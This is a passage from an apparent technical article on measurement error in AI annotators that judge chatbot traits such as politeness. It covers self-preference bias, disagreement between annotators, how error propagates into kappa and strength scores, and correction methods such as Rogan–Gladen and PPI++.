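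*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that evidence of self-preference weakens when other factors are controlled for. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own work and those it gave others' work, but nearly all the other annotators rated its work highly too. After accounting for quality and for how much annotators vary, the analysis found no significant self-preference across the ten annotators on any rated dimension.

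These results contradict Awuni and colleagues less than they seem to. Even if most of an annotator's raw preference for its own answers is error, a bias of several percentage points can remain. An equivalent baseline for trait votes would use pairs in which people find GPT-4o more polite to check whether Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly chooses a Gemini response more often than a Claude response. This requires human labels for the pairs with GPT-4o, which the existing human study does not cover.

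AI annotators can still favor their own responses when they are given a written criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), annotators decided whether responses met specific requirements. Some were clear enough for a program to check, such as a ban on commas. Even on these, 11 of 12 annotators were more likely to overlook a failure in their own responses than in those of unrelated models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

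On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were more susceptible than those about accuracy. The bias was also much stronger when annotators compared two responses than when they checked one response against a criterion. Votes on politeness and enthusiasm may therefore be prone to it, since they are comparative, subjective and about communication. However, annotators in these votes aren't asked which response is better, so a bias toward their own model family may affect the results less.

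### Several annotators and one written standard

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the other explanation, that annotators read the same words differently. The researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete OpenAI model specification, a long public document about how OpenAI's models should behave, and had each annotator judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

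Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The last column is calculated from these rates and the raw agreement.

| Annotators | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | about 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | about 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | about 0.50 |

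Fleiss' kappa across all three annotators was 0.42. Family bias is not an obvious cause of the disagreement, because the responses all came from OpenAI models and o3, which is also an OpenAI model, flagged almost as many of them as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight or error. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission a failure of factual accuracy. o3 was the stricter annotator in another case, about how banks assess loans. It faulted the response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it.

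Annotators that interpret a detailed specification this differently will probably also differ over a phrase as short as "is more polite". But the researchers chose scenarios in which values conflict, and most pairs of ordinary chatbot responses are probably easier to judge.

Using several annotators reduces the influence of any one of them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among annotators from five model families was at least as accurate as the individual annotators, and that it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The choice of annotators can still change the result. Awuni and colleagues found that when one annotator on a panel came from the same family as a candidate, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

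The rule for combining votes can matter even more. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models failed the specification 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if a flag from any one annotator was enough to count as a failure. If some annotators count compliments as politeness and others don't, the score from a majority vote would depend on how many of each are on the panel. Reporting each annotator's score separately would let readers see that Gemini-2.5-Pro is more polite than GPT-4o in one sense of the word and perhaps not in another.

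## How annotation errors carry over into a comparison of models

A politeness score relative to GPT-4o combines hundreds of votes, some of them wrong. If the annotator makes errors equally often whichever model wrote the more polite response, the score moves towards zero but keeps its sign. If its errors favour one model, the score can show a difference between two equally polite models or have the wrong sign.

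### Errors that do not depend on the model

Suppose a target model is the more polite one in a share w of the pairs where politeness applies, so that its true kappa is κ = 2w − 1. The annotator picks the wrong response with probability e, whichever model wrote it. The target then collects most of the votes it deserves and a few that it doesn't:

w′ = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

κ′ = 2w′ − 1 = (1 − 2e) × κ

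When Gemini-2.5-Flash and the human labellers both saw a difference in politeness, they picked the same response 87% of the time, so the error rate e could be about 0.13. A true kappa of 0.40 would then be measured as about 0.30, which is (1 − 2 × 0.13) × 0.40.

This kind of error is fairly harmless in a comparison of models. All scores on a given trait shrink by the same factor, so their signs and the order of the models stay correct, and two equally polite models still tie. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which studies tests of changes to AI systems, reaches the same result for a judge that is equally accurate on the old and new versions. The error distorts comparisons between traits more. With 95% agreement, a score for conciseness shrinks by a tenth and a score for politeness by about a quarter, so a model equally extreme on both traits would look more concise than polite.

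Using more prompts doesn't remove the bias that annotation errors cause. With 200 relevant pairs, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.30 runs from 0.16 to 0.43, which includes the true value of 0.40, but with 5,000 pairs it narrows to between 0.27 and 0.32 and excludes the true value.

Dividing the measured kappa by 1 − 2e would undo the shrinkage if the error rate e were known. But the 87% comes from as few as 15 pairs, so 1 − 2e could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.92. A measured kappa of 0.30 could therefore correspond to a true kappa of 0.33 or to an impossible value above 1.

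An annotator can also have different error rates for two models even if it is not influenced by which model wrote the text. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) argues that if a new version of an AI agent solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, a judge will miss more of its successes, even if it treats equivalent work from both versions alike. Similarly, an annotator may miss more wins by a model that shows politeness through deference, because deference is harder to spot than a "thank you".

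### Errors that depend on the model

Let m be the share of the target's deserved wins that the annotator misses, and f the share of its deserved losses that the annotator wrongly counts as wins. Then

w′ = w(1 − m) + (1 − w)f

κ′ = (1 − m − f) × κ + (f − m)

The first term is the shrinkage described earlier. The second term shifts the score up or down by a fixed amount and is zero only if m and f are equal.

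An annotator's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its errors favor one model. If two models are equally polite, each should win half the pairs. Suppose an annotator misses 5% of the pairs the first model should win but wrongly gives it 25% of those it should lose. The first model then wins 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60% of the votes and scores +0.20, even though the annotator is right in 85% of pairs. An annotator that gets 15% of each model's wins wrong would agree with people just as often, but would correctly report a tie.

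With the same error rates, the measured kappa is 0.70κ + 0.20:

| Pairs the first model should win | True kappa | Measured kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 40% | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.20 |
| 70% | +0.40 | +0.48 |

The measured score has the wrong sign whenever the true kappa is between −0.29 and 0. When the true kappa is +0.40, the two effects partly cancel, and the measured score is only slightly too high.

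Reversals also happen with real annotators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark answers to exam questions whose correct answers are known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the verdicts of Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, and those of Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in Qwen's. Favouritism doesn't explain the reversal, since Gemma 4 is related to Gemma 3, the model it underrated.

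*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found that an automatic scorer that performed well overall still exaggerated a difference between prompts. The study asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and measured how often they made unsupported claims under different follow-up prompts. The scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 (a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1), but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. On 300 matched cases, one prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, compared with 2.3 points according to the reference labels. This 7-point overstatement was statistically significant, but the differences in false alarms were not, and the reference labels came from another language model.

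If the annotator votes wrongly in a share E of all pairs, strength can be off by at most 2E, because each wrong vote turns a loss into a win, or the reverse, and so changes the difference between wins and losses by two.

### Errors about whether a trait applies

Strength also changes when the annotator misjudges relevance. Suppose politeness is actually relevant in 30 of 100 pairs, and the target model is more polite in 24 of them.

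| What the annotator does | Wins and losses | Kappa | Relevance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 24 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Overlooks half of the relevant pairs, at random | 12 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Adds 20 random votes | 34 and 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Adds 20 votes for responses with emojis, 15 of them the target's | 39 and 11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Overlooking half the relevant pairs halves the strength without changing kappa, while random extra votes lower kappa without changing the strength. An annotator that overlooked half the relevant pairs for one model and none for a second would report the second as twice as polite, even if the two were equally polite. The error in the last row is the most worrying for politeness, because Gemini-2.5-Flash reports differences in politeness more often than people do.

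Relevance can also differ for legitimate reasons. In the data of Findeis and colleagues, people's preference for politeness is about as strong in MultiPref (0.14) as in PRISM (0.15). Politeness applies to fewer pairs in MultiPref (34% against 58%) but has a higher kappa there (0.41 against 0.26).

### A gap too large to be annotator error

Meta released Llama-4-Maverick in April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version was running on Chatbot Arena, and some users reported that the two behaved differently. The Chatbot Arena team published a set of responses from the experimental version. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two directly rather than through GPT-4o.

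| Trait | Strength for the arena version |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics text | 0.96 |
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| compliments the user's question or prompt | 0.92 |
| has a friendlier tone | 0.92 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means that the annotator found the arena version more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs and less enthusiastic in at most 2.5%. If the two versions were actually equally enthusiastic, the annotator would have to be wrong in at least 47.5% of pairs, nearly always in the same direction. Even if it were wrong in 13% of pairs and every error favored the arena version, the true strength would be at least 0.95 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.69.

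A score of 0.95 also means that the annotator flipped at most 2.5% of its choices at random, because flipping a share e of them caps any model's score at 1 − 2e. The differences were probably obvious. Bias towards a model family is not a plausible cause either, since Meta made both versions and Google made the annotator.

Confusion between traits is harder to rule out. The arena version's responses are longer in nearly every pair, so an annotator that judged enthusiasm by length alone would also give that version a score near 0.97. The annotator probably did not do this, because it found Gemini-3-Pro clearly wordier than GPT-4o but no more enthusiastic. It is therefore safe to say that the arena version was much more enthusiastic, although length, bold type and compliments may have decided some close votes. Because one trait may influence the votes on another, the high scores in the table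 are not separate pieces of evidence.

### Why a gap of 0.1 is different

Far less error is enough to produce a strength of 0.1. An annotator can do so by judging one model's losses against GPT-4o as wins in 5% of all pairs, or by misjudging 2.5% of pairs for each of two models, in opposite directions.

Errors of this size are common. According to Findeis and colleagues, changing the annotator typically shifts the difference between two model families on one trait by around 0.1, and can shift it by as much as 0.54. For example, their published politeness scores average about 0.07 higher for the GPT models than for the Claude models when Gemini-2.5-Flash is the annotator, but about 0.12 lower when Claude-Haiku-4.5 is. Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming any difference between families on a single trait with a second annotator.

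Annotation errors are less likely to overturn conclusions that rest on many large differences. Findeis and colleagues report that the personality of GPT models changed more between versions than that of Claude or Gemini models. For each family, they took the largest difference between any two models on each trait and averaged these differences over all 40 traits, which gave 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. Repeating the calculation with the published Claude-Haiku-4.5 votes gives about 0.44 for GPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. GPT models still change the most, but Claude and Gemini are no longer tied.

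### Other prompts and another reference model

Even without annotation errors, a score may not hold for other kinds of prompts. Findeis and colleagues took the prompts for their model comparison from Chatbot Arena and filtered them by hand to avoid offensive content and personal information, so the scores don't measure how polite a model remains with an abusive user.

The strength for a set of prompts is the average of the strengths for each type of prompt, weighted by how common that type is. Suppose a model scores +0.30 on politeness when users ask for personal advice and −0.10 when they ask for code. With equal numbers of both, it scores +0.10. If 80% of the prompts are about code, it scores −0.02. Both results are correct, so a developer needs prompts that resemble the product's real use to know which one applies.

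For some traits, how often two responses differ depends heavily on the dataset. The responses differed in their use of bold or italic text in 60% of the Chatbot Arena pairs but only 2% of the PRISM pairs. Findeis and colleagues attribute such gaps to conversation topics, but the two datasets also used different sets of models, so topic may not be the only cause.

The choice of reference model can matter just as much. Suppose model A always writes 300 words and model B always writes 400. Against a reference that writes 350 words, A has a strength of −1 on "is more verbose" and B has a strength of +1. Against a reference that writes 200 words, both have a strength of +1, so the difference disappears. This happens because strength measures how often a model exceeds the reference, not by how much.

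In the real data, the verbosity scores of GPT-5.1-Chat (−0.85) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.74) are near the ends of the scale. A new model that wrote less than GPT-5.1-Chat could therefore score only slightly lower. Adding a second, much terser reference model would separate the new model from GPT-5.1-Chat. This would take 500 new responses and about 5,000 new pairs per annotator, since the responses from the ten models already exist.

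### Do two AI annotators share their errors?

Errors can also inflate a score when the labels on both sides come from language models, as with GPT-4-Turbo's preferences in MultiPref, which matched Gemini-2.5-Flash's trait votes more closely than people's did. Besides verbosity and structured formatting, the largest differences were on these traits:

| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4-Turbo |
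|---|---|---|---|
| uses more bold and italics text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Findeis and colleagues' explanation is that the AI annotator may follow simpler heuristics. They extend this explanation to non-experts, whose heuristics may be simpler than those of experts.

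People's scores may be smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's partly because people make more random errors, but that can't account for the whole pattern. If random errors were the only cause, the formula for model-independent errors would apply, and people's scores would be smaller by the same factor on every trait. Instead, the non-experts' scores are about 98% of GPT-4-Turbo's on verbosity and conciseness, but only about 75% to 80% on formal language and bold text.

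Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4-Turbo may also share errors. If Gemini-2.5-Flash mistakes heavily formatted responses for formal ones, and GPT-4-Turbo prefers heavily formatted responses, GPT-4-Turbo will appear to favour formality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem. Models marking other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-2.5-Flash come from different companies, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

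Shared errors should matter more for traits that are harder to judge. Yet GPT-4-Turbo's lead over the non-experts is as large on bold text, which a script can count, as on formal language, so it probably does favour bold text more than people do. That is some evidence against shared errors as the main cause, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4-Turbo's heuristics are simpler. A stronger preference for formatting is not necessarily a simpler heuristic, and GPT-4-Turbo hardly differs from the non-experts on length.

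Two checks would test this further. The Feedback Forensics web app reports how often the preferred response is the longer one. This figure involves no AI annotator, so it can't contain shared errors. The second check uses all 40 trait votes together. If simpler heuristics are the reason, the votes should predict GPT-4-Turbo's choices better than they predict people's choices, even when the votes come from a third company's model.

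### Correcting scores with human labels

If people label some of the pairs, researchers can estimate m and f and reverse the effect of the errors. Solving the earlier equation for the true share of wins gives

w = (w′ − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example with two equally polite models, this is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 0.50, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI annotators and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how much better than guessing the annotator is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires an annotator that does better than guessing. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the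 estimates.

The method works well when an accurate annotator labels one large set of similar items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two comments from different reviews were similar. The model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, for a J of 0.84. The paper used those 164 labels to correct the rate of similar pairs among 65,704, assuming that the model's error rates were the same throughout.

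Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. It starts from the human average and uses the AI votes only to improve it:

corrected score = H + λ × (V − V_L)

H is the average of the human labels, V_L is the AI annotator's average on the same pairs, and V is its average on the unlabelled pairs. A later version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. If the annotator is useless, λ falls to about 0 and the estimate is just the human average.

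This formula suits trait votes because strength is an average of votes of 1, −1 and 0, so the correction also covers errors about whether a trait is relevant. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash, as annotator, gave Gemini-2.5-Pro a politeness score of 0.47. Suppose people labelled 100 of those pairs and their votes averaged 0.10, while the annotator's votes averaged 0.45 on the same 100 and 0.47 on the rest. With λ = 1, the corrected score would be 0.10 + (0.47 − 0.45) = 0.12.

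The table shows each method's results for the two equally polite models, with 500 AI votes and 100 further pairs that both people and the annotator judge. All the pairs are relevant, and the margins are approximate.

| Method | Expected kappa | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI votes alone | +0.20 | ±0.09 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±0.20 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0 | ±0.23 |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±0.15 |

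With this few labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. It uses them only to estimate the AI annotator's error rates, although they also show directly which model won. Crayton had the same problem with 48 labels per prompt. The correction changed one estimated difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The difference in the reference labels was 7.0 points.

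### One set of labels for several models

The main attraction of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that researchers can measure the error rates once and reuse them for every model. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the errors don't depend on the model, which is exactly what is in doubt. Fiedler tested the shortcut on the exam questions. These are the estimated differences in accuracy between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with Mistral Large as the judge:

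| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| AI verdicts alone | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.009 | +0.149 |

Sharing the labels made the raw result worse in both subjects. Separate labels for each model removed most of that error, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for biology then ran from −0.64 to 0.53. PPI++ did best, though it overestimated the difference in biology, where its interval of 0.06 to 0.24 did not contain the true value. No correction can help much when the judge is barely better than guessing, as it was on Gemma 3's biology answers, with a J of 0.09.

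Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. The comparison can still be wrong when that difference is small. In mathematics, the two values of J were not clearly different, but the shared correction still produced a gap between the models where there was almost none.

The existing human labels for Feedback Forensics can't serve as shared labels either, because they don't cover the comparisons with GPT-4o. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only where the labelled data cover the target, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. Labelling 100 pairs for each of the ten models would take 1,000 human judgements per trait, about as many as each of the two labellers in the existing study made across all ten traits combined.

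### How much labelling the AI votes save

For an average like strength, there is a simple limit. If r is the correlation between the AI votes and the human labels, then even with unlimited AI votes, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without them. When both models win equally often and errors are equally common in both directions, r equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement between annotator and people.

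| Agreement with people | What 100 human labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 68% | about 116 |
| 87% | about 221 |
| 95% | about 526 |

The first row matches GPT-5.2's 68.34% agreement with human preferences in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). AI votes of that quality barely reduce the number of human labels needed, so the paper uses only those comparisons where a classifier expects the model to agree with people. The other two rows match Gemini-2.5-Flash's choices on politeness and conciseness. To estimate the kappa for politeness within ±0.05, people would have to label about 1,540 relevant pairs without AI labels, or about 700 with unlimited AI labels.

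*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites an earlier paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". The possible saving in human annotation is about a factor of two for politeness. It is larger for conciseness, at least in pairs where the AI annotator and people agree that the trait applies.

How researchers choose the pairs also matters. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises using automatic scores first to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they are worth their full cost. For politeness, researchers could sort the pairs by the AI vote and draw some from each group, including None, so that people don't spend most of their time on pairs without a difference. They would then need to weight the results by the size of each group, because an unweighted sample of difficult pairs would make an annotator look much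 worse than it is. Crayton's scorer, for example, had an F1 of 0.669 in a sample with many hard cases, against 0.916 in a balanced one.

Corrections that need no human labels are riskier. One such correction assumes that length is a bias and statistically removes its effect from the votes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on news summaries for which humans rated longer texts higher. The judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The same correction could make judgments of politeness less accurate, because courteous phrases make a text longer.

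### Annotators from several families

Adding a second or third AI annotator costs much less than collecting human labels. An annotation bill of under $150 included all the votes from Claude-Haiku-4.5.

Averaging the annotators' scores reduces their biases only as far as the biases differ. If each of K annotators has a bias of typical size s, and the biases have a correlation of c, the typical bias of the average is

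s × √(c + (1 − c)/K)

If the bias of a single AI annotator has standard deviation s, averaging two annotators with unrelated biases reduces it to 0.71s. If the correlation c between their biases is 0.5, two annotators give 0.87s, and even an unlimited number can't get below 0.71s. Human labels don't have this limit, since enough of them can remove a bias that every AI annotator shares.

Using several annotators is therefore better for finding doubtful results than for correcting them. A model whose scores differ by 0.3 between annotators is a good candidate for human labelling. But researchers should also have people label a random sample of the pairs on which the annotators agree, because any error that all the annotators share will be among these pairs.
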